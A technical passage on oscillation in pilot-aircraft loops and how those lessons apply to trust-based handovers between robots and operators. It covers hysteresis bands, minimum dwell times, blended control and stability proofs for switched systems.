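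Category II adds limits on how far or how fast the aircraft's control surfaces can move. If the pilot's commands change faster than a surface can follow, the surface keeps moving in the old direction for a while after the pilot reverses the stick. This extra delay depends on how large and rapid the pilot's movements are, so gentle flying does not reveal it. *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples*, a National Research Council appendix (1997), analyzes an aircraft that handles very well, with a total delay of 0.3 seconds and a phase margin of about 25 degrees. Moving the stick just 10 to 20% further can eliminate the phase margin, which is equivalent to suddenly adding 0.12 seconds of delay.

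Category III involves an abrupt change in the aircraft's response or the pilot's behaviour, such as when the aircraft's software switches modes or the pilot starts tracking something else. This changes the characteristics of the loop, so a way of flying that worked before may be wrong afterwards.

This last category is the closest to switching between a robot and its operator, because a handover instantly replaces one controller with another. In 1960, the automatic stabiliser of a T-38 training jet began causing a small, fast pitch oscillation. The pilot switched it off and took over. Within a cycle or so the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and later 8 g, close to its design limits. It recovered when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

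The committee found that a sudden takeover from automation makes oscillation more likely, and that the problem is worse if the automation has been masking a change in the aircraft. It cites the 1994 crash of an ATR 72 airliner at Roselawn, Illinois, as an example. Severe icing is thought to have weakened the aircraft's roll control while the autopilot masked the effect, and the pilots never regained stable flight after the autopilot disconnected. A ground robot that automatically compensates for a slipping wheel could surprise its operator in a similar way.

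### The Space Shuttle landing test of 1977

Before the Space Shuttle went into orbit, NASA released an unpowered test vehicle from a Boeing 747 and had pilots glide it to a landing. The first four landings, on a dry lakebed, went well, and pilots rated the pitch control as good. On the fifth flight, the pilot tried to land precisely on a concrete runway, and the vehicle began to oscillate close to the ground.

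*Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation Experienced on the Approach and Landing* (Smith, 1981) traced the start of the oscillation to large, fairly rapid pitch commands the pilot made to try to control the rate of descent. The elevons, the control surfaces on the rear edge of the wings, reached a software speed limit of 20 degrees per second. They controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch had priority, so little capacity remained for roll. When the main wheels touched the runway, a disturbance started a second oscillation from side to side. The two oscillations together lasted more than 12 seconds. By one estimate, the control system had an equivalent delay of up to 0.38 seconds, not counting any extra lag from the speed limit.

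Other features of the design made the oscillation worse. Powers (1984) explains in *Active Control Technology Experience With the Space Shuttle in the Landing Regime* that the controller became more sensitive the further the pilot moved it, so the gain rose as the oscillation grew. The pilot also sat near the vehicle's center of rotation and felt no vertical motion until about half a second after a pitch command.

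Engineers made two main changes. They added a filter that estimated how fast the pilot was moving the controller back and forth and made the controller less sensitive when the movements became rapid. They also changed the landing procedure so that pilots touched down at a chosen speed instead of at a fixed point on the runway, which reduced the need for high gain. Tests with an F-8 research aircraft support the second change, because added delay did much more harm when pilots had to land on an exact spot than when they could land anywhere on the runway. According to Powers, the filter did not significantly improve the Shuttle's handling, but it gave some protection against large oscillations.

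### The YF-22 and Gripen accidents

On April 25, 1992, a YF-22, the test aircraft for the F-22 fighter, made two low passes over a runway in California. On the second, the pilot selected afterburners and raised the landing gear while thrust vectoring, which steers an aircraft by turning its engine nozzles, was on. Raising the gear changed how the software translated stick movements into pitch commands, so a small movement had a much larger effect than the pilot expected. From a height of about 12 metres, the aircraft pitched up and down four or five times, then hit the runway. The pilot escaped, but the aircraft was a total loss.

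The National Research Council reports that investigators found no malfunction, although the pilot at first thought something had failed. The designers had not analysed thrust vectoring at low height and speed. Under the test procedures, crews were supposed to turn it off in those conditions, but this crew had not. The control surfaces also reached their maximum speed, so the event combined a change of mode with the extra delay typical of category II. Investigators could not reproduce the event with pilots in a simulator.

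Engineers chose a more conventional control design for the production F-22. According to the National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events* (1997), one reason was that standard analysis methods had not clearly matched pilots' comments on the YF-22.

Saab's JAS 39 Gripen fighter had two accidents in its early years. The first was in 1989, although the National Research Council dates it to 1990 and lists it only as a category II or III oscillation during an approach. The second, at a public display in Stockholm in 1993, is much better documented. The pilot rolled sharply back to level flight to accelerate in front of the crowd. This drove the control surfaces to their limits, the aircraft rolled further than expected, and the pilot reversed the stick. The surfaces could no longer keep up with both the pilot and the automatic stabiliser.

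The delay between a pitch command and the aircraft's response grew from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. In the crossover model, a delay of 0.8 seconds makes any gain above 2 unstable, even if the pilot reacts instantly. The nose pitched up steeply, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Nobody was hurt. Saab's engineers developed software to reduce the delay that builds up at the speed limits. They also developed a test that moves the stick repeatedly from one extreme to the other.

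### Remedies in aviation

Removing delay and lowering gain are the most direct remedies, and engineers often combine them. After a C-17 transport aircraft rocked from side to side on an approach in 1993, its designers made the roll control less sensitive and removed unnecessary filters that added delay. Averaging a trust estimate adds delay in the same way. Airbus made the A320 less sensitive to sideways movements of the stick after about ten incidents in gusty wind. The change was optional at first, and in 1995 an A320 without it rolled from side to side for 30 seconds while approaching Washington.

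The committee prefers to deal with speed limits by designing the system so that commands can never exceed what the control surfaces can do. Where that is impossible, software can compensate for some of the delay, though not always reliably. *Flight Evaluation of an Aircraft with Side- and Center-Stick Controllers* describes an algorithm that greatly improved an aircraft's performance in one study but initially helped less in a second.

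The National Research Council recommends having as few modes as possible, making the transitions between them smooth, and keeping the aircraft's response consistent with what the pilot expects.

Engineers need demanding tests to find a susceptible design before it causes an accident. The first five test pilots of the Boeing 777 had no trouble landing, and the oscillation did not appear until the programme's 35th landing. Engineers then reproduced it by asking pilots to hold the nose at an exact angle while rolling along the runway.

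Gradually increasing the difficulty of a test may not reveal an aircraft's tendency to oscillate. US Navy pilots testing a backup control system on an F-14 approached a refuelling hose in stages and found excellent handling to within about 1.5 metres of it. On contact, the aircraft began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. In a later, similar event, the pilot's commands tripled in size just before contact, as the pilot stopped following the tanker and began aiming for the small basket at the end of the hose.

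### How far the comparison with trust holds

Lee and See's argument about slow trust depends on the same principle, but applying the phase margin or the three categories to trust is an analogy, not a finding.

The analogy can hold despite the difference in speed, because stability depends on the product of gain and delay. Suppose a system adjusts a robot's share of control gradually, and the whole loop follows the crossover equation with w at 0.003 per second, a thousandth of the value for the aircraft in the first example. The loop would become unstable at a delay of 8.7 minutes instead of 0.52 seconds. A trust estimate that is a minute late would be harmless in this loop but would destabilize one that reacts within seconds.

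In both fields, testing the parts separately can also miss oscillation in the complete loop. The aircraft in these cases were usually stable without pilot input, and a trust estimator may likewise perform well on recordings but make a robot switch back and forth between modes once it controls the mode. Experience with the F-14 and the 777 suggests that tests should cover the complete loop, with many different operators and with tasks that make them react strongly. A new kind of terrain, a fault or a software update could trigger oscillation, as the change in the YF-22's controls did. Operators under stress may also react more sharply to a robot's mistakes, but the evidence about pilots' gain does not establish that.

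The comparison is weaker on measurement, because instruments measure an aircraft's pitch directly and almost at once, while software has to infer trust. Optimo's typical error of 0.16 is larger than the 0.10 band in the worked examples. Raising the gain or reducing the delay would not correct that error.

An aircraft's nose also keeps turning for as long as the command lasts, but trust levels off in the two-mode model, so a delay alone does not always start a cycle. A pilot, however, can make small corrections, while most of the allocation rules described so far give control entirely to one side or the other. With a single threshold, such a rule can keep the loop oscillating no matter how short the delay is, whereas in the crossover model an oscillation dies away unless wD reaches 90 degrees.

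The Shuttle's filter would be hard to copy for trust, because it relied on oscillations being fast. It needed only two or three seconds of movement, a little more than one cycle, to recognise one. In the earlier example with a five-minute delay, one cycle of trust took 37.5 minutes, so software watching for a repeated pattern would need most of an hour. Letting go is also a less attractive remedy, because an operator who stops the switching by staying in manual mode leaves the robot idle, whereas an aircraft usually keeps flying stably after the pilot releases the stick.

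The aviation results apply almost directly to robots in one situation, when an operator takes over a moving robot and becomes its pilot, in a loop that runs in seconds. With illustrative numbers again, if the operator and the vehicle together have a delay of 0.3 seconds and the video link adds 0.25 seconds, steering with a gain of 3 is unstable, although the same operator could steer the robot steadily without the link. A takeover caused by low trust could therefore start an oscillation in the robot's motion. If the operator blamed their own driving, their self-confidence would fall, and in Gao and Lee's model that would favour giving control back to the robot even if trust in it had not changed.

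## Hysteresis bands and minimum times between switches

A hysteresis band can limit how often a robot changes modes by filtering out small changes in trust. A minimum dwell time does so by keeping the robot in each mode for at least a set period. Each method can fail where the other works, so a rule that combines them covers more cases.

### One trust trace under four rules

The table uses an invented series of trust estimates, one per minute. The robot has already been in control for some time when the series starts. The single threshold is 0.60, and the band runs from 0.55 to 0.65. The timer rule uses the single threshold but keeps each mode for at least three minutes. The last column combines the band and the timer.

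| Minute | Estimate | Single threshold | Band | Timer | Band and timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| 1 | 0.59 | Operator | Robot | Operator | Robot |
| 2 | 0.61 | Robot | Robot | Operator | Robot |
| 3 | 0.58 | Operator | Robot | Operator | Robot |
| 4 | 0.62 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| 5 | 0.53 | Operator | Operator | Robot | Operator |
| 6 | 0.57 | Operator | Operator | Robot | Operator |
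| 7 | 0.61 | Robot | Operator | Robot | Operator |
| 8 | 0.66 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| 9 | 0.50 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Robot |
| 10 | 0.70 | Robot | Robot | Operator | Robot |
| 11 | 0.50 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| 12 | 0.70 | Robot | Robot | Robot | Operator |
| Switches | | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

From minute 1 to minute 4, the estimate stays within 0.02 of the single threshold, and the single-threshold rule switches modes with each new estimate. Under the band, these small movements don't change the mode. The timer rule lets the operator take over at minute 1, when the estimate is just below 0.60, and then keeps the robot idle until minute 4. At minute 5, when the estimate falls to 0.53, the timer blocks a takeover that the band allows.

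From minute 9, the estimate jumps between 0.50 and 0.70, perhaps because of a loose sensor. Each jump crosses the whole band, so the band alone permits a switch every minute. The timer prevents this because it limits switching whatever the cause. A minimum of three minutes between switches allows at most 20 an hour.

A timer does not remove the cause of chattering. Suppose trust stays at the single threshold and random errors push half of the estimates above it and half below. If the software checks once a second, it will usually switch within a couple of seconds of the timer running out, so control will change hands about every three minutes. A band several times wider than the typical error would prevent most of those switches, just as a band stopped Gao and Lee's simulated operators from constantly swapping modes.

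### The combined algorithm

The combined rule needs to store only the current mode and the time of the last switch. L and H are the lower and upper thresholds. Each time a new estimate arrives, the software follows these steps:

1. If the current mode has lasted less than its minimum time, keep it and wait for the next estimate.
2. If the robot has control and the estimate is below L, give control to the operator and restart the timer.
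3. If the operator has control and the estimate is above H, give control to the robot and restart the timer.
4. Otherwise, keep the current mode.

This algorithm discards any crossing that happens while the timer is running. At minute 9 in the table, it ignores an estimate of 0.50, and by minute 10 the estimate is high again. A version that stored the crossing would hand over as soon as the timer ran out, regardless of the latest estimate. Discarding the crossing is better if the dip was a sensor error, but storing it is safer if the robot had a brief fault that could return.

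*Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation* (Rusnock, 2013) discusses these remedies for automation that switches on and off too quickly. It also discusses checking the signal less often, which makes the system less precise, and requiring the signal to stay past the threshold for a minimum time. If the band in the table required two successive estimates past a threshold, the robot would keep control throughout, but every genuine takeover would come at least a minute later.

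Rusnock cites an experiment by Clamann, Wright and Kaber (2002) as a successful use of two thresholds. Automation turned on when performance fell one standard deviation below a preset mean and turned off when performance rose one standard deviation above that mean. The band is only two standard deviations wide, and a band of that width let through about one in six in the earlier calculation of false switches.

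### What a wide band and a long timer cost

A wider band makes the loop respond more slowly to real changes. In the two-mode model, suppose trust is 0.8 when a fault lowers the level of trust that the robot's results support to 0.2. Someone repairs the fault just as the operator takes over, and trust then drifts back towards the operator's prior belief of 0.8. Both rates are 0.1 per minute, as before, and all values are illustrative.

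| Thresholds | Width of the band | Time the faulty robot keeps control | Time the repaired robot stays idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 and 0.625 | 0.05 | 4.7 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.10 | 5.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| 0.45 and 0.75 | 0.30 | 8.8 minutes | 19.5 minutes |
| 0.35 and 0.85 | 0.50 | 13.9 minutes | For ever |

The idle time grows faster than the time with a faulty robot in control because trust changes more slowly as it approaches 0.8. A designer who widens the band to reduce switching may therefore cause much more disuse than expected.

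A timer has no effect if each mode would have lasted longer than the minimum anyway. In the earlier example with constant rates, trust fell by 0.02 per minute and rose by 0.01, so the robot had control for five minutes at a time and the operator for ten. A three-minute timer would make no difference. An eight-minute timer would keep the robot in control for three more minutes, during which trust would fall to 0.49 instead of stopping at 0.55. Trust would then take 16 minutes to return to 0.65, and the whole cycle would last 24 minutes instead of 15.

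The more serious drawback is that a timer can block a takeover. If a robot moving at one metre per second develops a fault just after getting control back, a three-minute timer lets it travel up to 180 metres before a drop in trust can end autonomous mode. The delay is the same for a minor fault as for a complete failure, whereas a hysteresis band responds sooner when trust falls faster.

### Exceptions for danger and operator commands

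Designers therefore add an exception before the first step. If the operator asks for control or a safety monitor detects danger, the software hands over or stops the robot at once, ignoring the trust estimate, the band and the timer. In an emergency, an extra switch does less harm than a delay. An operator's request is also better evidence of what they want than an estimate of their trust.

De Greef and Arciszewski make a similar division in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, for a system that helps a warship's crew identify and respond to nearby ships and aircraft. Their "global aiding" takes over part of the work when the operator has too much to do, and gives it back when the workload falls. "Local aiding" is a safety net for a single urgent case that the operator has missed, such as an incoming missile that the crew has not engaged by a certain distance.

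In their system, work moves from the human to the machine when there is danger, the opposite of a robot handing over to its operator. Local aiding also deals only with the missed object and does not reassign the rest of the work. Similarly, a robot could brake for an obstacle without changing who is in control, so emergencies would not add mode changes.

An exception that does change the mode can cause chattering again. Suppose a robot hands control to the operator whenever it comes within one metre of an obstacle, and the operator backs it away to 1.1 metres. The danger has passed and trust is still high. If the exception also cancels the minimum time in manual mode, the software immediately returns control to the robot, which drives forward and triggers the exception again. The loop can repeat every few seconds without any change in trust.

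One solution is to let the exception bypass the timer only when taking control away from the robot. Returning control to the robot would still have to wait for the timer and the upper threshold. With a minimum of 30 seconds in manual mode, the system could then switch at most four times a minute, compared with two if the same timer applied in both modes. The distance to the obstacle can also have a band, so that an alarm that starts at one metre ends only at two.

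This limit fails if the operator can also send the robot back to work immediately. The designer can still bar the software from undoing an operator's command for a minimum time, but then only the operator can prevent rapid switching. False alarms are another weakness, because they bypass even a carefully chosen band.

### Unequal thresholds and timers

A blocked takeover is often more dangerous than a delayed return, which is a reason to let the operator take over quickly and return control to the robot slowly. Unequal timers can do this without allowing more switches. Suppose the robot must keep control for at least five seconds and the operator for at least 120. A full cycle then takes at least 125 seconds, the same as with two timers of 62.5 seconds, but the longest wait for a takeover falls from 62.5 seconds to five. The drawback is that a robot that has recovered may have to wait two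 minutes to regain control.

The case for unequal thresholds depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose a minute with a sound robot idle is a loss of 1, a minute with a faulty robot in control is a loss of 9, and the operator's own driving adds no loss. If q is the probability that the robot is faulty, the expected loss per minute is 9q with the robot in control and 1 − q under manual control. Manual control has the lower expected loss whenever q is above 0.1.

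The same calculation applies when the operator is deciding whether to return control. Unequal losses therefore justify raising both thresholds, so that the robot needs more trust to start work and to continue, but they do not by themselves justify a wider gap. The reasons for a gap are errors in the estimate and the losses from switching itself.

There are also arguments against favouring the operator. Many people's trust already falls faster than it recovers, so even symmetric thresholds produce a quick takeover and a slow return. Adding unequal thresholds and timers may duplicate this caution and leave a good robot idle. Low trust is also only indirect evidence of a fault, and an operator who is distracted or has to take over in the middle of a turn may do worse than the robot. The direction of any bias should depend on how well the operator and the robot are each likely to perform next,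 which a trust estimate alone cannot show.

### Switching rules based on workload and performance

Research on when automation should start and stop offers some evidence about these rules, but the studies by Rusnock, by IJtsma and colleagues, and by de Greef and Arciszewski use workload or performance as the trigger, not trust. The feedback depends on the trigger. When high workload turns automation on, the automation reduces the workload, which can turn it off again almost immediately. A takeover caused by low trust does not restore trust as directly.

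Rusnock compared switching rules in a computer simulation for a thesis, and later published the work with the thesis supervisor, Christopher Geiger. The simulated operator watched a map for changes and looked for threats in video from a ground robot. When workload reached a threshold, software took over the map task. The operator model drew on data from real people, and its workload predictions agreed well with people's own ratings, but no people took part in the tests of the switching rules.

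In the main comparison, automation always turned on at a workload of 24, and Rusnock varied either the workload at which it turned off or the minimum time it stayed on. The table gives average workload in the most demanding of the six situations.

| Rule | Average workload |
|---|---|
| No automation | 20.6 |
| Off below 24 (no band) | 16.5 |
| Off below 10 | 16.0 |
| Off below 5 | 13.1 |
| Off below 24, but on for at least 1 second | 13.0 |
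| Off below 24, but on for at least 10 seconds | 11.3 |
| Off below 24, but on for at least 30 seconds | 10.5 |

In all six situations, even a one-second minimum reduced workload more than the widest band did. Rusnock therefore preferred a fixed duration for reducing workload. But operators noticed fewer changes on the map when automation stayed on longer, so Rusnock preferred a lower threshold for turning it off where awareness mattered more.

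The bands probably had little effect because each activity in the model adds a fixed amount to workload, so the total jumps and rarely stops inside the band. Changing the workload threshold for turning automation on produced a similar pattern. Results hardly differed between thresholds of 10 and 24, or between 25 and 40, but changed clearly between 24 and 25. Trust usually changes more gradually, so a band should matter more for trust than it did here. Rusnock did not report the number of switches, so the results do not show which rule made control steadier. Rusnock left rules that combine a threshold with a minimum duration for future work.

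*Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at Delft that varied the threshold for starting automated help with air traffic control. Participants changed the headings of simulated aircraft to keep them apart. The software began to offer solutions after one, two or three decisions that created new conflicts between aircraft, and withdrew this help after 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to reject a solution before the software carried it out.

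With a threshold of one bad decision, help was active 24% of the time on average, and significantly less at each higher threshold. The lowest threshold also led to the fewest warnings of aircraft coming too close. However, overall workload did not fall. Participants reported slightly less mental demand but more effort and frustration, although these differences were not statistically significant.

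Some of the frustration came from the software's narrow criteria for a good decision. Participants sometimes created a conflict on purpose, intending to resolve it a moment later, and the software classified this as a mistake. A trust-based system could make a similar error if it classified a planned takeover as distrust. A band or timer would reduce the number of such errors but could not correct the misclassification that causes them.

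The participants were students and university staff, and IJtsma and colleagues analysed data from 16 of them. The help always lasted 30 seconds, so the experiment shows the effect of the threshold for starting it but not of different rules for stopping it.

De Greef and Arciszewski proposed triggering adaptive help by combining the number and difficulty of the ships and aircraft on the display with two signs of falling performance: slower reactions, and more disagreements between the operator's picture of the situation and the computer's. They then examined records from eight Dutch naval personnel working without adaptive help. In scenarios with more ambiguous contacts, participants reacted more slowly and had more work waiting, but did not report a higher workload.

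De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their workload comfortable by paying less attention to distant contacts and accepting more risk. A system that relied only on workload ratings would have missed the problem, whatever band or timer it used, because the ratings did not change when they should have.

### Thresholds on trust, risk and workload

Jeevanandam and Jain did include trust in their model of 16 drivers, alongside perceived risk and mental workload. Each of the three follows an equation of the same form, with its own values of a, b and c. For trust it is

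T(k + 1) = a × T(k) + b × d(k) + c

where k counts seconds and d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The value of a sets how much of the present level carries over, b is the effect of the construction zone, and c is a constant push. In the model, a driver who still considers the risk low keeps using the automation even after trust has fallen below its threshold. With three numbers for each equation and three thresholds, the model has 12 parameters, which Jeevanandam and Jain could fit to about eight minutes of one person's driving.

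Suppose only trust matters, and let a = 0.98, b = −0.006 and c = 0.014. Trust settles at 0.7 on ordinary roads and moves towards 0.4 in a construction zone. With a threshold of 0.55, the driver takes over after 35 seconds in the zone. A band from 0.50 to 0.60 would delay the takeover to 55 seconds, by which time the car might have left a short zone.

Jeevanandam and Jain collected the data by pausing the simulator at intersections and asking drivers to rate all three states. The automation never made a mistake, but the drivers did not know it was fully reliable. For nine of the 16 drivers, the model's typical error for each of the three ratings was at most 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1.

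The model was more than 80% accurate for 13 of the 16 drivers, but this is weaker support for the thresholds than it seems. For three of those 13, none of the predicted states ever crossed a threshold, so the model predicted that the driver would stay in one mode. Across all 16, predicted trust crossed its threshold for nine drivers, predicted perceived risk for five and predicted workload for one. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest that workload mattered so little because the drivers had no second task.

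Perceived risk typically changed fastest and trust slowest. A minimum time between switches chosen to suit slow changes in trust could therefore block a driver who has good reason to react quickly to a new risk. The thresholds varied between people, so a hysteresis band would need to be set around each person's own threshold. Someone with a trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4 is much closer to taking over than someone with a trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3.

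### Blending commands instead of switching

A system can avoid jumps between modes by continuously mixing the operator's commands with the robot's. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration*, simulated a robot arm that works this way. The force that turns each joint is

applied torque = α × operator's torque + (1 − α) × robot's torque

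where α is the operator's share. The software calculates a target for α from attention and trust, keeps it between 0.15 and 0.85, and moves the actual share smoothly towards it, covering about 63% of the distance in a third of a second.

In this system, low trust or attention gives the robot more control, because the software treats both as signs that the operator is in a poor state to steer. This is the reverse of a rule that leaves work to the robot when trust is high. Between two thresholds, at 0.5 and 0.7 on a combined score for attention and trust, the operator's share of control rises gradually with the score. The target for that share is the same at a given score whether the score is rising or falling, so the thresholds do not form a hysteresis band.

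Blended control can still oscillate if the trust estimate is late, and a simple case shows when. Suppose the robot's share rises steadily from zero to full control as estimated trust rises across a range of width m. Trust falls at a rate r1 when the robot has full control, rises at r2 when the operator does, and changes at a weighted average of the two in between. If the estimate is late by D, trust follows the crossover equation from the account of pilots, with a gain of (r1 + r2)/m. For oscillations to die away, the range has to be wider than

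0.64 × (r1 + r2) × D.

With the earlier illustrative rates of 0.02 and 0.01 per minute and a delay of five minutes, the minimum width of the range is about 0.10. If the range is 0.05 wide, the swings grow until the robot's share reaches its limits, and control keeps moving between the operator and the robot. A wide enough range prevents this but makes the share respond less to a given change in trust, so designers who use blending must still trade responsiveness against stability.

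Yang, Li and colleagues prove that the operator's share of control stays within its limits and that the arm's motion stays bounded under certain assumptions. Neither result rules out the share oscillating forever. In their model, trust depends on attention and faults but not on who has control, so the simulation cannot show whether a full trust loop would settle.

Averaging two commands can also be dangerous. If the operator steers to the left of an obstacle and the robot steers to the right, the average may go straight into it. Yang, Li and colleagues address this with a separate safety controller that adjusts the robot's torque to keep the arm away from obstacles. The arm stayed within the safety limits in all four simulations, each of which assumed a different limit on the operator's force. But its typical tracking error rose from 1.27 to 2.43 as the assumed force limit increased, because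 the controller left a larger safety margin.

The safety controller works only if the robot always has some control, so the operator's share never exceeds 0.85. This limit prevents a complete takeover on command, so a system that needs one would have to add a switch to manual mode.

Yang, Li and colleagues also compared their method with one that kept the shares fixed. The fixed version did slightly better on an index of tracking accuracy, safety and effort, but the adaptive version did better on a broader index that increases with how much the operator's share changes over time. Oscillation could raise a score on such an index, so a fair test of steadiness would have to penalize unnecessary changes in the share.

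## Stability proofs for systems that switch between human and robot control

A robot that is stable both under its own software and under its operator can still swing further and further off course if control passes between them at the wrong moments. Control engineers have proved that certain conditions rule this out. Most of their proofs don't include trust in the system, so they can guarantee stable motion without showing that trust or the control mode ever settles.

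### Two stable modes that are unstable together

A switched system has several sets of dynamics and a rule that determines which one is active. In *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) give the example of a car with a manual gearbox, in which the throttle affects the speed differently in each gear and the driver decides when to change. They point out that switching between stable systems can cause instability, and that switching between unstable ones can sometimes produce stability.

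The standard example of the first effect comes from *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems* (Branicky, 1998). It has two quantities, x and y, which should both be zero. They could be two measures of how far a robot has strayed from its intended motion.

mode 1: dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −100x − y

mode 2: dx/dt = −x + 100y, dy/dt = −10x − y

On a graph of y against x, the state in either mode alone spirals clockwise towards zero, shrinking by about 18% per turn. The spiral is about three times as tall as it is wide in mode 1, and about three times as wide as it is tall in mode 2.

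Suppose mode 1 applies whenever the state is moving from the horizontal axis to the vertical axis, and mode 2 applies whenever it is moving from the vertical axis to the horizontal axis. Each mode then carries the state outwards to the far end of its spiral, and the other mode takes over before the state moves back in. The distance from zero roughly triples in each quarter turn, which takes a twentieth of a second, and is 82 times as large after one full turn.

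Stability depends on the timing of the switches as well as their number. If the two modes alternated a thousand times a second, the state would follow their average, a round spiral towards zero. Such rapid switching, or chattering, is therefore not always unstable, and a slower rhythm that matches the system's own oscillation can be worse. An operator could produce that slower rhythm by taking over at each visible swerve and letting go once it had passed.

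### Lyapunov functions

Nobody can check every possible sequence of switches, so engineers look for a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity V that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. One example is the energy of a pendulum with friction. Friction keeps removing energy, so we can tell without solving the equations for its swing that the pendulum must end up hanging still.

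In the example, V1 = 10x² + y² decreases in mode 1 and V2 = x² + 10y² decreases in mode 2, each at a rate of twice its current value per second.

The strongest kind of proof uses a common Lyapunov function, a single function that decreases over time in every mode. No sequence of switches can then make the system unstable, whether the operator takes over because of low trust, boredom or a false alarm. The proof assumes that the operator's own driving is stable and predictable enough to count as one of the modes. The two spirals cannot have a common function, because some sequence of switches between them makes the system unstable.

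When the modes have no common Lyapunov function, each mode can have its own. In *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1993) proved a stability condition for systems in which a controller, a computer or a human operator chooses the mode. Each mode's function must fall while the mode is active, and each time the mode starts again, its function must be lower than when the mode last ended. For example, if the robot's function is at 5 when the operator takes over, the robot may take control again only when that function is below 5.

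The proof for two modes uses three circles around the target. The outer circle is a limit that the state must not cross. The middle circle is small enough that a state starting inside it stays within the outer circle under either mode, and the inner circle is small enough that a state starting inside it stays within the middle one. If the state starts in the inner circle, it is still in the middle circle at the first switch, so the second mode's function starts at a value too low for the state to reach the outer circle. The condition prevents either function from restarting at a higher value, so the state never leaves the outer circle. This proves that the state stays close to the target, but not that it reaches it.

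The condition does not include trust, so a handover based on trust can easily break it. For example, the operator's trust may rise above the upper threshold while their driving has raised the robot's function from 5 to 8, and returning control at that moment would break the condition. Software could check both trust and the function before returning control, but it would need a good measurement of the robot's state and might delay the handover to a capable robot.

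### The average dwell-time theorem

A limit on the switching rate is easier to enforce than a check at every handover. If each mode is stable and enough time passes between switches, any increase in V at one switch decays before the next. Shorten and colleagues use the term "dwell-time problem" for the question of how long that interval must be.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that switching among stable linear systems is safe if it is slow on average. Over any period of t seconds, the number of switches N must satisfy

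N ≤ N0 + t/τ

where τ is the average dwell time and N0, the chatter bound, allows for short bursts. With τ = 4 seconds and N0 = 3, the system may switch up to eight times in 20 seconds, and three of those switches may come almost at once.

Two numbers determine how large τ must be. While a mode is active, its function falls at a rate λ, so that after t seconds it has shrunk by a factor of e^(−λt). At a switch, the new mode's function may be higher than the old one's, but by no more than a factor μ. After N switches, therefore,

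V(t) ≤ μ^N × e^(−λt) × V(0).

Replacing N with its limit gives

V(t) ≤ μ^N0 × e^(−(λ − ln(μ)/τ)t) × V(0).

This bound shrinks towards zero if the average dwell time τ is greater than ln(μ)/λ. For example, if μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, τ has to exceed about 2.8 seconds.

For the two spirals, λ is 2 per second and μ is 10, so the theorem requires an average of more than 1.15 seconds between switches. This is close to the true limit, because switching every 1.14 seconds can still make the state grow by nearly 1% each time. In most systems the required interval is further above the true limit, because V rarely rises by the full factor μ at every switch.

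A system that eventually settles can still move far from its equilibrium first. With μ = 4, λ = 0.5, τ = 4 and N0 = 3, the bound on V starts at 64 times the initial value of V and takes 27 seconds to fall below that initial value. If V measures squared distance from the equilibrium, the robot could move eight times as far from it as it was at the start and still satisfy the bound, even if that meant hitting a wall. A safety limit on position therefore needs a separate proof.

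The theorem places no condition on the cause of a switch, so trust can be the trigger as long as something limits the rate of switching, as a timer does directly. Hespanha and Morse also showed that one type of hysteresis can make switching slow on average in adaptive control, where software chooses among several controllers. Their result does not establish that a fixed band on a noisy trust estimate will also slow switching. In the earlier example of a loose sensor, the estimate crossed the whole band at every reading.

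Some transitions disturb a system more than others, and the required dwell time can reflect this. Suppose a takeover by the operator can raise V by a factor of 9, but a return to the robot can raise it by a factor of only 1.2. With λ = 0.5, a single dwell time for both transitions must be 4.4 seconds. With separate dwell times, the operator must keep control for at least 4.4 seconds but the robot for only 0.4. Liao (2023) used dwell times that depend on the transition. Like the original theorem, these dwell times restrict when a switch may occur and do not by themselves describe how trust changes.

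Delays add further conditions for stability. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* considers linear systems in which the controller receives both the state and information about mode changes late. It proves that these systems are stable when the delays stay below certain limits and the average dwell time stays above a minimum. A remote operator could face both delays, and might briefly steer as if the previous mode still applied. But the paper applies its result to networks of agents trying to reach agreement, not to human operators.

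### Modes with different equilibria

All the stability results above assume that every mode has the same target, but handovers often break this assumption. For example, a robot might keep to the middle of a corridor while its operator prefers to stay near the left wall. Each handover then starts a movement from one path to the other, even if both drive well.

Trust has the same problem in the two-mode model, where its target is P in autonomous mode and T0 in manual mode. If these were equal, (T − P)² would be a common Lyapunov function and trust would settle however the modes switched. But in the example that cycled forever, P was 0.4 and T0 was 0.8. The next table shows how trust behaves if a timer alone changes the mode, with both rates at 0.1 per minute.

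| Time in each mode | Swing in trust |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.10 |
| 20 minutes | 0.30 |
| 60 minutes | 0.40 |

Slower switching stabilises the two spirals, but it widens the swing in trust until trust moves the whole distance between the targets. A longer dwell time here reduces the number of handovers but does not help trust settle.

Proofs for modes with different targets usually aim for boundedness instead, which means that the state ends up within some region and stays there. Suppose that each switch multiplies V by at most μ and also adds at most c, because the new mode measures distance from a different target. If each mode lasts at least τ seconds and μe^(−λτ) is below 1, the value of V just after a switch eventually comes down to roughly

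c / (1 − μe^(−λτ))

or less. With μ = 4, λ = 0.5 and τ = 4, this is 2.2c. A longer dwell time brings the bound closer to c but never below it.

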